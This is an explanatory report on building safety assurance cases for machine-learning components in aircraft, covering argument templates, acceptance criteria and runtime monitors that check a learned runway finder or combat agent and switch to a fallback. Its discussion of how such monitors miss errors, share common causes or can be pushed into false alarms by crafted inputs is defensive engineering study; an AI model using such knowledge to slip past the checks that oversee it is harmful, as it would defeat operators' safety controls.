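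Vague acceptance criteria cause problems later. In its slides, NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, calls for expectations that define a likelihood that a machine "will be successful most of the time". That is a sensible start, but a tester would still need to know the required success rate, the conditions and the task.

A precise target can be just as hard to measure. The fleet would take a century to make 1,000,000 landings, so nobody can check the overall target by waiting for accidents. The component's share is easier to check, because a year's 10,000 landings should contain about ten misleading estimates if the component only just meets its limit. The monitor's share is harder, because testers can only observe a miss when the component gives a misleading estimate, and at ten a year the fleet would need 100 years to produce 1,000 of them. The developer will have to create misleading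 estimates artificially and explain why a monitor that catches those will also catch the real ones.

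## Building the argument from a template

Once the developer and the authority have agreed the acceptance criteria, the developer needs an argument that connects the evidence to those criteria. A template, which much of the literature calls a pattern, is a reusable argument structure with blanks for the particular system. Bloomfield and colleagues at the consultancy Adelard wrote a set of templates for Dstl with two modest systems in mind: a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. Both have only passive defences, such as armour, so safety seldom conflicts with the mission. The cargo aircraft has much in common with them.

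The top claim in the set of templates is that the system is acceptably safe. The two subclaims supporting it are that the system meets its safety requirements when it enters service and that it will continue to meet them. A side claim is that the requirements capture all the behaviour that safety depends on. The set has templates for requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, runtime monitors and changes in service.

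### The five blocks and their side claims

The five CAE blocks that make up these templates came from a study of real safety cases. Each block requires a different kind of side claim. The figures in these examples are illustrative.

| Block | Example from the cargo aircraft | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition: split a claim into parts | "Accurate in the ODD" becomes "accurate by day" and "accurate at dusk" | The ODD contains no other light conditions |
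| Substitution: replace one object with an equivalent | "The network on the aircraft is accurate" becomes "the network on the test computer is accurate" | Both computers give the same outputs |
| Concretion: make a vague claim precise | "Accurate enough" becomes "within five metres" | An error of five metres keeps the aircraft on the runway |
| Calculation or proof: work out a value | Two rates of 1 in 1,000 give 1 in 1,000,000 | The two failures are independent |
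| Evidence incorporation: attach evidence to a claim | A test report supports "the network met its limit on the recorded approaches" | The report is trustworthy |

A reviewer can check each block of a case for its side claim. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their diagrams to save space, but warn that a real case must state and justify them. A developer who copies one of these diagrams unchanged will also omit any side claims missing from it.

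A report used as evidence may appear to show a result and still be unreliable, so the writer also has to argue that it is trustworthy, perhaps by pointing to competent staff, configuration records and good security. Those records need to be trustworthy too, so the writer has to decide how far to take the argument. If the same reasons for trust apply throughout the case, the writer can give them once, under a separate claim.

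Bloomfield and colleagues also want the claim directly above a piece of evidence to be an agreed fact. For example, a test report can establish that the network stayed within its limit on every recorded approach in snow. That the network is safe in snow is an inference, which the writer has to defend further up the argument.

### The requirements template

The top claim here is that a system that satisfies its safety requirements is acceptably safe. Its three subclaims are the tests that the acceptance criteria also had to pass, and each needs its own evidence:

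- **The requirements are well-defined,** meaning clear, testable, traceable and possible to meet. The evidence is the minutes of a review by people who know the system and how to test machine learning.
- **The requirements are complete.** They cover every identified hazard, the relevant safety laws and standards, and other rules that affect safety, such as data protection. The evidence includes a table that traces each hazard to its requirements and another that records compliance with each standard.
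- **The requirements are valid.** Meeting them makes the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The evidence includes a risk assessment, simulations, experience with similar systems and a cost-benefit analysis of further controls.

The developer uses the template twice, once for the whole system and once for the learned component. For the component, Bloomfield and colleagues treat the training data as the source of most of the low-level requirements, so checking that these requirements are "well-defined" means checking the data. The labels have to be correct and consistent, and the images have to represent the conditions of use. For example, a box marking the runway in an image should enclose the whole runway without a wide margin.

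They also suggest grouping and tagging images by hazard, without giving the tags to the training algorithm. A reviewer could then find every image of a wet taxiway in low sun and see how the network performed on them. That would show that the developer had considered the hazard and tested for it, but not that the network handles every wet taxiway, because nobody can trace the requirement to particular weights.

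Compliance with standards is probably the weakest part of the template, because so few standards exist for learned components. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a developer could comply with all of them and still leave doubt about whether the case covers good practice.

### The hazard analysis template

The requirements template depends on a list of hazards, so a second template supports the claim that the hazard analysis is complete and valid. Its first three subclaims cover the inputs to the analysis, and the rest cover the outputs.

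| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The risk criteria are adequate | Approved risk matrices for each group of people at risk |
| The method suits the system | Verified checklists, the method's track record, a justification for any simulator |
| The analysts are competent | Qualifications and experience, including with this type of machine learning |
| The analysis identifies all relevant scenarios | Review minutes, an analysis of the ODD, simulation results, incident reports |
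| It identifies all credible causes | An analysis of causes and consequences, simulation results, incident reports |
| It identifies all potential controls | A list of controls with a review of their feasibility, feedback from service |

In effect, the writer argues that competent people using a suitable method will find the hazards that matter. This shows diligence but cannot prove that no hazard is missing. Bloomfield and colleagues ask only for a demonstration that the analysts used all reasonable means. An assessor can test the list of hazards by comparing it with any surprises in trials.

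The structure would suit any technology, but some of the subclaims are harder to support for an autonomous system. An aircraft with no pilot has fewer operational controls, since nobody on board can follow a procedure. The analysts also have to decide who counts as "involved", because the tolerable risk may be higher for people who work with the aircraft than for bystanders. The driver of the fuel truck, for example, might belong to either group. They also need a likelihood for each failure of the network, and they can't take it from the usual tables of equipment failure rates.

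### The learned sensor template

The sensor template starts with the claim "Sensor has property P", where P is left for the writer to fill in. For the runway finder, P would be the limit on misleading estimates. The writer first separates out claims about the conventional parts, such as the camera's tolerance of heat and damp, which ordinary bench tests can support. The claim about the learned part then has two branches.

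The development branch has four subclaims. The first is that the algorithm suits the task, which published research and earlier use can support. The second is that the software platform and tools are trustworthy. The third is that the data are sufficient, varied, checked and relevant. The fourth is that competent staff followed a defined training process and got the right results.

The trials branch draws on tests in pure simulation, on the real onboard computer in a simulated world, at a controlled test site, and in open trials. Tests later in this sequence are generally more realistic but harder to control and repeat. A simulator can put a truck on the runway a thousand times without risk to anyone, but crude images may make the network behave differently than it would in flight.

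A side claim must justify how the writer combines the two branches. Bloomfield and colleagues call it "extremely important and technically challenging". One method they cite is to form a cautious prior belief from the development evidence and then update it with the trial results.

They also warn against relying on general image collections. Good results on a public benchmark may show that the software is sound and can process 20 images a second, but they are unlikely to show how accurate the network will be in a particular application. A network for finding runways would need tests on runways like those in its ODD.

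### The sensor template filled in

The upper part of the argument for the cargo aircraft might look like this. The figures are again illustrative, and "Requirement 7" is an invented requirement that limits the size and duration of an error below a specified height.

- **Claim 1:** Within the ODD, the component gives a misleading estimate in no more than 1 of 1,000 landings.
  - **Argument 1 (concretion):** An estimate is misleading if it breaks Requirement 7.
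    - **Side claim 1:** Estimates that meet Requirement 7 keep the aircraft on the runway.
      - **Evidence 1:** Simulated landings with errors right at the limit.
    - **Claim 2:** The component breaks Requirement 7 in no more than 1 of 1,000 landings.
      - **Argument 2 (decomposition):** Treat the hardware and the trained network separately.
        - **Side claim 2:** Nothing else in the component can corrupt the estimate.
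          - **Evidence 2:** Analysis of the path from the lens to the flight controls.
        - **Claim 3:** A hardware fault causes a missing estimate, not a misleading one.
          - **Evidence 3:** Bench tests with deliberate faults.
        - **Claim 4:** On working hardware, the network breaks Requirement 7 in no more than 1 of 1,000 landings.

Claim 4 then divides into the development and trials branches:

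- **Argument 3 (calculation):** Combine the confidence from development with the results of trials.
  - **Side claim 3:** The method of combining them is valid.
    - **Evidence 4:** Independent statistical review.
  - **Claim 5:** The way the team developed the network gives good reason to expect this performance.
    - **Evidence 5:** Design review of the network and its software libraries.
    - **Evidence 6:** Audit of the image labels against the runway survey.
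    - **Evidence 7:** Audit of the training images against the ODD.
    - **Evidence 8:** Training log and staff records.
  - **Claim 6:** The network achieved this performance in trials that represent the ODD.
    - **Evidence 9:** Report on recorded approaches to airfields outside the training data.
    - **Evidence 10:** Simulator results for rare conditions, with a comparison of real and simulated images of the same approaches.
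    - **Evidence 11:** Flight-trial report.

Filling in the blanks can expose mistakes. Claim 3 contains one that is easy to miss. A loose camera mount could shift every image sideways and produce an estimate that is wrong but plausible. The developer would have to find a way to detect the shift or count hardware faults toward the limit of 1 in 1,000, which would leave less of that limit for the network's errors.

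Claims 5 and 6 each still need an argument and a side claim explaining why their evidence is enough. Evidence 7, for example, might be a thorough audit that found no images of snow. The writer should replace the title of Evidence 7 with the fact the audit establishes, such as "the training images include every condition in the ODD", and an assessor should check that the audit found this.

### York's AMLAS and SACE

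Two University of York guides set out the work a team has to do, and the team builds the argument as it does that work. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS, 2021) covers learned components in six stages, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE, 2022) covers whole systems in eight. Each stage has activities, a list of documents to produce and a GSN template that refers to those documents.

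| Stage | What the team does | Nearest part of the Dstl set |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS 1: scoping | Describes the component, its setting and the safety requirements it has to meet | Top-level argument |
| AMLAS 2: requirements | Turns those into performance and robustness requirements for the model | Requirements template, applied to the component |
| AMLAS 3: data | Sets requirements for the data, then collects and checks them | Sensor template, data subclaim |
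| AMLAS 4: learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and selects one | Sensor template, algorithm and training subclaims |
| AMLAS 5: verification | Checks the chosen model independently on data the developers have not used | Sensor template, trials branch |
| AMLAS 6: deployment | Integrates the model and tests it within the system | Trials branch and monitor template |
| SACE 1: operating context | Defines what the system does and where | Hazard template, scenarios |
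| SACE 2: hazardous scenarios | Finds the situations in which it could cause harm | Hazard template, scenarios |
| SACE 3: safe operating concept | States how it must behave to stay safe in them | Requirements template, validity |
| SACE 4: safety requirements | Breaks this down into requirements for each level of the design | Requirements template |
| SACE 5: design | Shows that the design at each level can meet them | Top-level argument; no separate template |
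| SACE 6: hazardous failures | Finds and manages failures that could cause harm | Hazard template, causes and controls |
| SACE 7: operation out of context | Keeps the system safe outside its intended conditions | Monitor template |
| SACE 8: verification | Shows that the finished system meets its requirements | Sensor template, trials branch, extended to the system |

The York documents differ mainly in scope. In AMLAS, the developer takes the component's safety requirements from the wider system's safety process and argues that the network meets them. If those requirements omit, for example, a limit on how long an error may last, the aircraft can be unsafe even when the AMLAS argument is flawless. SACE covers the analysis that should catch such an omission, and a team can use AMLAS within SACE for each learned component.

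York's stages are easier to turn into a project plan because they specify what to produce and in what order, but CAE blocks are better at showing the reason for each step. The runway finder's developers could reasonably use AMLAS to organise the work and then check the resulting argument for missing side claims. SACE deals more fully with design than the Dstl templates, which cover neither the integration of people, AI and conventional software nor the platforms on which learned components run.

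### A proposal for AI that keeps changing

The Dstl and York documents mostly assume that the developer knows what a component is for before training it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that this does not hold for generative AI and for agents that act on their own. Most of them work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They give three reasons why older safety cases are not enough:

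- Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training.
- Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare outputs with.
- An outside supplier may update the model without the system owner's control.

Lee and colleagues say that existing templates, including Adelard's, cover too few kinds of claim, argument and evidence. They sort claims into assertions, constraints and capabilities. A team can argue for a claim by demonstrating it, comparing the system with another, explaining causes, weighing risks or appealing to norms. They also list seven families of evidence, including experiments, formal methods, expert judgement and field data. The categories can overlap, and are meant to give organisations a common vocabulary, since "robustness claim" may mean different things to different teams.

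They reserve "pattern" for a smaller fragment that developers can reuse inside a template. Their four patterns cover abilities discovered during evaluation, comparison with an existing system when there is no right answer, repeated updates, and decisions based on a risk threshold. They also want developers to link the case to live measurements, so that it changes with the system. Their worked example is an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders.

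Little of this changes the case for the runway finder, which has a single task, correct answers established by survey, and frozen weights that its developer controls. It would matter more if the operator added a planning assistant built on a supplier's language model. The best available argument might then be that the assistant's routes are no riskier than those of the human planners it replaces. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons weaken the argument, because nobody may ever have certified the existing system. If the human planners' routes were never safe enough, showing that the assistant's are no riskier does not help much.

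### A published case from air traffic control

Complete public assurance cases for aviation systems that use machine learning are hard to find. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed outline of one. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system, which users can update with data from the original. This one represents the airspace above 19,500 feet that controllers at London Area Control manage, and the exercises that trainee controllers take. NATS, Britain's main air traffic service provider, built it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft.

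The top claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". It makes no claim about safety, because the twin is a research tool and does not control real traffic. Keane and colleagues support it with four strategies and eleven property claims, which correspond to GSN goals:

| Strategy | Property claims | Examples of evidence | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The data are relevant and complete; they are accurate and intact | Checks against defined limits; comparison of live and historical data | Live data need separate processing and continuous checks |
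| Virtual airspace | It represents real data; it replays real flights accurately; it generates realistic new scenarios | Software tests; comparison of replayed and recorded flights | It cannot yet represent holding patterns or conditional instructions |
| Flight prediction | It matches the training college's simulator; its average predictions match real flights; it captures their uncertainty | Errors in position and height; comparison with BADA, the industry's standard model | No fixed pass mark for uncertainty |
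| AI agents | The connection to them is complete and fast enough; users can measure their performance; the agents can explain their plans | Timing tests; records of aircraft that came too close; expert review | Fuel use has to be estimated; an agent and the twin together may need another case |

Each strategy depends on the one before it. The researchers compare the flight predictor with the twin's replay of past flights, and the replay with the processed data. This helps them locate an error, but the predictor could match the replay perfectly and still be wrong if the data were wrong. In their example, a record changes "descend when ready" to "descend now". A simulated aircraft would then start down too early, so they use radar data to measure the pilot's real delay and correct the record.

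Keane and colleagues work through two claims in detail. The first is that GPT-5, a language model, can generate the traffic scenario a user asks for. They varied the number of aircraft (from 2 to 30), routes and crossings, as well as the length of the scenario, and averaged the results over ten invented sectors. They set the pass mark at 100%, reasoning that a scenario that does not match the request is useless for training. GPT-5 reached 100% when the researchers told it about its errors, and came close without that help.

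This criterion is clear and the evidence matches it, but it applies to carefully prepared requests. The researchers still planned to test whether rewording a request changes the result, and to have controllers judge the more complex scenarios. They also assume that others have adequately documented and checked GPT-5's training, an assumption that would be hard to justify for a network that lands an aircraft.

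The second claim is that the predictor reproduces the natural variation among descending Boeing 737-800s. The simulated and real cumulative distributions of the time an aircraft takes to reach the bottom of its descent differed by at most 0.158, which means that the share of aircraft that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The simulated times would have to shift by 31.8 seconds on average to match the real ones.

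Whether 31.8 seconds is good enough depends on the use, and the researchers set no threshold. They judge the predictor by whether the distributions look alike and whether it improves on their earlier versions. A poor predictor could pass the second test if its predecessor was worse. To support the top claim, they would need to work out how large the error can be before an AI agent learns the wrong behaviour in training.

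Keane and colleagues describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce, and do not claim to have assured the twin. They had not yet published the whole case. It is useful as an example partly because readers can see which claims have results, which have only a plan and which have no pass mark.

### Judging a template

Chowdhury (2021) sets a more demanding standard for templates in *Assurance Case Templates*, a doctoral thesis at McMaster University in Canada. Chowdhury defines a template as a complete assurance case for a family of products, written before the developer builds any of them.

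The template has optional paths, because products in the same family differ and developers can support a claim in more than one way. For the cargo aircraft, one path might apply only to versions with a second camera. Another might always require tests and add mathematical analysis where feasible. The template has to specify which paths are optional and which exclude each other. Otherwise, a developer could omit an inconvenient branch and claim it was optional.

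Every blank for evidence needs an acceptance criterion, which states what must be true of the evidence for it to support the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues generally name a type of evidence but give no criterion. In their requirements template, "minutes of a requirements review" would fill the blank even if the reviewers had concluded that the requirements were unusable. A developer who uses the Dstl templates should add a criterion to each blank before collecting the evidence.

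A template based on a standard should also cover the whole standard. Chowdhury developed ten principles for turning a standard into a template and applied them to ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. None of the 519 requirements counted had proved impossible to include. But covering the whole standard may not be enough for the argument. The template also needed a top-level claim, absent from ISO 26262, that the vehicle operates within its designers' assumptions. For the cargo aircraft, the equivalent claim would be that the operator keeps it inside the ODD.

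Chowdhury also proposes twelve criteria for evaluating a finished case:

- **Structure:** correct syntax, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency.
- **Content:** a convincing basis, rigour of argument, quality of the hazard analysis, completeness, handling of repeated arguments, ALARP and confidence.

An assessor can apply much of the first group of criteria to an empty template. Several criteria in the second group, such as the quality of the hazard analysis, mean little until someone has filled in the template. Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues (2019) earlier explained how developers and outside evaluators would use the criteria. The thesis gives the two groups of criteria separate procedures and tries them on a small assurance case for a coffee cup. This example shows how the procedures work, but an aircraft's case would be far larger, and Chowdhury notes that one person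 would struggle to evaluate a case of that size.

A template can contain too much detail. Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026) identify unnecessary system detail as a major obstacle to understanding and reusing arguments. For instance, a claim about the runway finder that includes the camera's model number will need rewriting when the supplier changes, even if the new camera meets the same specification.

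### Form-filling and scaffolding

The obvious objection to templates is that they encourage form-filling. A developer can fill every blank with a report title and produce a case that looks finished without having thought about the aircraft, much as some offshore safety cases made poor installations look better than they were. A familiar layout could make this harder to notice, because an assessor who has seen the same diagram many times may stop reading it closely.

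Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the objection. They distinguish a template for a legal will, where the lawyer has done the thinking and the user fills in the details, from a Microsoft Word template, which handles routine matters and leaves the thinking to the user. They describe their own templates as "scaffolding for the user", and so surround each diagram with pages of discussion. Their tests for a good template include whether it guides people without stopping them from thinking beyond it, and whether developers can produce the evidence.

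That reply describes how they want people to use the templates. They reported good feedback from a wide audience but had not yet filled in the templates for a specific vehicle, so they had little evidence of how a contractor with a deadline would behave. Chowdhury's approach is closer to the legal will, and its advantage is that it fixes the acceptance criteria before the results are in. It is probably best to follow Chowdhury's approach but make the developer write the side claims from scratch, since those depend most on the particular system.

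An assessor can also ask what the developer changed in the template, and why. The Dstl sensor template uses the example of a camera that classifies objects, and much of its suggested evidence concerns how often a system detects things such as traffic lights. The runway finder has to measure a position, so a developer who kept the template's original metrics could show that the network detects a runway in nearly every image without showing that it locates the runway correctly.

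## Adding a runtime monitor to the argument

The filled-in sensor template supports a limit of one misleading estimate in 1,000 landings, but the target for the aircraft is one off-runway landing in 1,000,000 (both figures are illustrative). The developer is relying on a runtime monitor to meet the aircraft target. This separate function checks the learned component in operation and switches to a safe fallback when a check fails. The Military Aviation Authority's call for architectural mitigation suggests this kind of design. A monitor might also justify a lower DAL for the network, which would help because the draft industry standard goes no higher than DAL C.

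On each approach, the cargo aircraft would work like this:

1. The network estimates the runway's position from the camera image.
2. The monitor compares the estimate with a position calculated from other sensors.
3. While the two agree, the flight controls follow the network.
4. If they differ by more than a set threshold, a switch disconnects the network and connects the fallback, a conventional program that makes the aircraft climb away.

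The monitor, switch and fallback are ordinary software and hardware, so the developer can assure them by the usual methods. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that the network may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture stops this from affecting safety.

### The ASTM practice for aircraft

The main published description of this design is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. ASTM, an American standards body, wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind. It calls the untrusted part the "complex function", which can be anything not developed to accepted aerospace practices, including a neural network or a part bought from the car industry.

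Four other parts surround the complex function, and the developer has to build each to the level of rigour that the safety assessment demands:

- **Input manager:** checks incoming data before the other trusted parts use them. It would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example.
- **Safety monitor:** watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both, and decides which source should be in control.
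- **Switch:** obeys only the monitor, and connects exactly one source at any time.
- **Recovery function:** provides the fallback, using only data that the input manager has passed.

ASTM also distinguishes an outer limit from an inner one. Crossing the outer limit means the whole arrangement has failed, so the monitor acts at the inner limit, while there is still room to recover. For the cargo aircraft, the outer limit might be 15 metres from the centreline and the inner limit 8 metres (illustrative figures).

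The ground-collision system on American F-16s follows the same pattern, with the pilot as the complex function. Pilots are licensed but can be disoriented or unconscious, so the system takes over when a crash is imminent and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

This architecture lets developers change the complex function after certification with less effect on the approval, because the safety argument rests mainly on the other parts. But ASTM warns them not to use the architecture as a substitute for designing the complex function well. For the cargo aircraft, for example, retraining that doubled the number of misleading estimates would result in twice as many accidents, even with the same monitor.

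### What has to be true

The argument holds only if the monitor detects the danger in time, the fallback is safe when started from any state in which the monitor can trigger it, and the system switches to the fallback correctly.

ASTM requires the developer to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery. As an illustration, suppose the cargo aircraft descends at 3 metres per second. The monitor takes 2 seconds to confirm a disagreement, and the switch and engine take another 3, so the aircraft sinks 15 metres before it responds. If it needs 5 more metres to stop descending, the monitor cannot prevent ground contact when an error begins below 20 metres, which is about the last 7 seconds of the landing. The developer might stop using the camera below that height and steer on the last agreed position, or show that touching the ground during a climb-away is safe.

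The fallback has its own limits, such as fuel, engine power and terrain. ASTM defines the system's coverage as the overlap between the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which the fallback can deal with it. It requires the designer to ensure the system is used only within that overlap. At an airfield with a hill beyond the runway, a climb might be safe only if it begins above 60 metres. If the monitor cannot compare positions reliably until the aircraft is below 50 metres, the system does not protect the aircraft at that airfield, even though the monitor and the fallback both meet their specifications.

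The switch seldom operates, so a fault in it could go unnoticed for months, until a landing that needs the switch. The developer should therefore have the aircraft test it before each flight. Switch failures also count against the target. If the switch fails on 1 demand in 1,000, it uses up the whole allowance for missed errors, even with a perfect monitor.

### The Dstl monitor template

The set of templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl includes one for this architecture. Its top levels, adapted to the cargo aircraft, look like this:

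- **Claim 1:** A misleading estimate causes an off-runway landing in no more than 1 of 1,000,000 landings.
  - **Argument 1 (decomposition):** Consider the learned component, the guards and the recovery action.
    - **Side claim 1:** Together, the three are enough to establish Claim 1.
    - **Claim 2:** The component gives a misleading estimate in no more than 1 of 1,000 landings.
    - **Claim 3:** The guards detect all but 1 in 1,000 of those estimates, in time to act.
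    - **Claim 4:** The recovery action is safe whenever a guard calls for it.

Bloomfield and colleagues see nothing remarkable in this structure. The difficult reasoning is in the side claim, which has to rule out failures that defeat several parts at once. They then divide Claim 3 among three kinds of guard:

| Guard | What it checks | Example for the runway finder | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
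| Environmental | Whether conditions are ones the component can handle | A light sensor that detects dusk | An error in good conditions |
| Health | Whether the component's internal state or stability suggests trouble | Small changes to the image that move the estimate a long way | An estimate that is stable but wrong |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds | An estimate that jumps 30 metres between images | A wrong estimate inside the bounds |

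Some environmental checks are simple, but subtle differences from the training data are harder to detect. In one method, the network learns to output a confidence value, *c*, along with its prediction, *P*. During training, the algorithm scores *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the correct answer. Low confidence moves the scored answer towards *T* but incurs a penalty, so the network scores best by outputting low confidence only where its prediction is likely to be wrong. Because *c* is not a probability, the developer has to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes.

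A health guard can use attribution-based confidence, a method originally developed for classifiers. It alters the parts of the input that most influence the answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. This can detect an unstable answer but may miss unfamiliar conditions. For example, if the runway finder has learned to follow a hangar, it may keep following it after small changes to the image.

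Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because the guards need more assurance than the component they check. They also doubt that a confidence value from the network would be independent enough to use alone. The cargo aircraft's monitor therefore has to rely mainly on comparison with other sensors.

The choice of those sensors could undermine the reason for using a camera. If the project justified the network because an enemy can jam satellite positioning, a monitor that depends on satellites will be useless during jamming. The aircraft would then have to abandon every landing or land without a monitor. A ground radar could provide an independent check, but if it is accurate enough to guide the landing, a reviewer may ask why the aircraft needs the network.

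### When one cause defeats both parts

Multiplying the component's rate by the monitor's miss rate gives the target only if the two fail independently. Suppose that 1% of misleading estimates come from a cause that also blinds the monitor, and that the monitor still misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest. With these illustrative figures, its overall miss rate is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099, or about 1.1%

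The component gives a misleading estimate in 1 of 1,000 landings, so accidents occur in about 1.1 of every 100,000 landings, eleven times the target. A fleet that makes 10,000 landings a year would have an accident roughly every nine years instead of once a century.

A better monitor would hardly help, because even if it caught every error without a shared cause, the fleet would still have one accident in 100,000 landings, ten times the target. To meet the target without removing the shared cause, the developer would have to cut misleading estimates to about 1 in 11,000 landings.

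Misleading estimates are too rare in service for the developer to measure the shared fraction there. Artificial tests of the monitor's miss rate can include only the shared causes that testers have thought of.

The developer therefore has to look in the design for causes of error that the component and the monitor share. One candidate is the sensor that measures which way the aircraft is pointing. The component uses that angle to turn a position in the image into metres, and the monitor may use it to interpret a radar bearing. If both use the sensor and it is wrong by one degree, both positions shift by about 17 metres in the same direction at a range of one kilometre, and the monitor detects no disagreement.

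Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input and a separate computer. The developer should estimate any remaining dependence and include it in the calculation. They also distinguish errors that happen together from errors that also agree. Rain may degrade several sensors at once, but they will probably be wrong in different ways, so comparing them can reveal the problem. An object missing from all the training data is more dangerous, because every learned sensor may miss it and their agreement will look like confirmation.

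### Collins Aerospace's collision-avoidance network

Collins Aerospace and partners including Boeing applied the architecture to a neural network that plans how an aircraft should avoid another one, as Cofer (2023) describes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The intruding aircraft broadcasts its position by radio. When the test aircraft detects a conflict, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose an avoidance plan. The runtime-assurance software predicts the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, assesses the separation between them and selects a plan.

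The demonstration covered encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. The defective network was the most useful for the assurance argument, because a good network might never trigger the monitor. In an earlier demonstration, a network steered a taxiing aircraft inside an architecture based on the 2017 edition of F3269. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the architecture kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

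The partners also used a mathematical verification tool, Marabou, on Boeing's collision-avoidance network. They found that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the shortest distance they analysed. This failure is a good reason to have a monitor, and it shows that analysis before flight can find errors that the monitor would otherwise have to catch.

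The programme showed that engineers can build the architecture around a real network and put it on an aircraft, but Cofer gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate and does not say which scenarios the aircraft flew. The task also suits a monitor because software can calculate the distance between two predicted paths. Cofer expects image-processing networks to remain difficult to approve at the highest levels of assurance. Because the intruder's position comes from its own broadcast, a wrong broadcast could cause errors in the network, the backup planner and the monitor at the same time.

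### The learned combat agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight controls. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, it carried agents that had learned air combat by reinforcement learning. The agents trained in billions of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations omitted the aircraft's structural limits, which the team added before the agents flew.

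The aircraft has several layers of protection. It confines experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do, which leaves room for recovery (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*). If an experiment crosses a limit, automatic safety trips switch it off and restore normal F-16 handling. The last layer is a safety pilot on board.

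The agents first flew in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 test flights up to September 2023, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the programme. That month the X-62A began dogfights against a crewed F-16, first defending and later attacking, and often came within 2,000 feet of it. According to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, the safety pilots did not have to take control in the earlier flights or use their safety switch in the dogfights.

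This is good evidence that a learned agent can fly a fighter close to another aircraft in a carefully managed test, but it is much weaker evidence about the monitor. A test in which the pilot never takes over provides no evidence of how well a takeover works, and the record does not show how often the automatic trips operated. The Air Force has not released the results of the dogfights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A's tests left out real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. An unpiloted cargo aircraft has no safety pilot, so it could not rely on the same protection.

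#### A monitor that blends commands

A later test on the same aircraft put the monitor under more strain. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that gradually reduces the pilot's control instead of switching it off. Its software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback, a level 180-degree turn. It records the smallest margin, *h*, to any limit along the way, and checks that the aircraft could complete the turn. It then combines the two commands:

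command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally, but as the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the fallback takes full control. The constant β sets how late the system intervenes. This design is one way to meet the condition on the fallback, because the software keeps checking that the turn is still available.

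In September 2024, pilots flew 14 test points over five flights and tried to break the limits. The system kept the aircraft inside its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace. It limited g-force more simply, by capping the command, but the measured force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded differently from the model. The aircraft also bounced gently near an altitude limit, and the system intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

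The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft with no wind, and the overshoots show why a developer also has to justify that model. The system supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related method to a neural network on a model of the X-62A, but only in simulation.

### What false alarms cost

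An earlier detection threshold gives the fallback more room but also produces more false alarms. ASTM advises developers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate in the aircraft's specification and to prevent "chattering", or rapid switching to the fallback and back. The cargo aircraft could avoid chattering by completing every climb-away it begins.

If the monitor rejects 1 good approach in 20, as in the earlier example, the fleet will have about 500 false alarms a year and ten genuine ones, so only about 2% of alarms will be real. Each needless climb-away also carries some risk of an accident. If that risk is 1 in 100,000, the false alarms alone will cause an accident every 200 years on average, half the rate that the target allows for misleading estimates.

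False alarms can also come in runs, and after three in a row the aircraft may run short of fuel. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in 1 of 8,000 attempts to land, or about once a year. But if glare caused the first alarm, the glare will probably still be there on the next approach. If each alarm gives the next approach a 50% chance of another, three in a row will occur in 1 of 80 attempts, or about 125 times a year. These figures are all illustrative. The developer could limit the number of attempts and require enough fuel to reach another airfield.

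An enemy may even try to cause false alarms. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that someone could design inputs to push a confidence value out of range and force the system into a degraded state. For example, a pattern beside the runway could stop the cargo aircraft from delivering supplies without making it crash.

### Tasks with no simple check or safe fallback

A monitor is worth building only if someone can define a region of behaviour that is both safe and useful, and if checking that behaviour stays within it is easier than checking the learned component itself. Landing meets that test reasonably well, because a runway has a known position. Recognising a military target does not, because "military truck" and "civilian truck" are both physically plausible answers. A monitor that could reliably tell which was correct would have to solve the same recognition problem.

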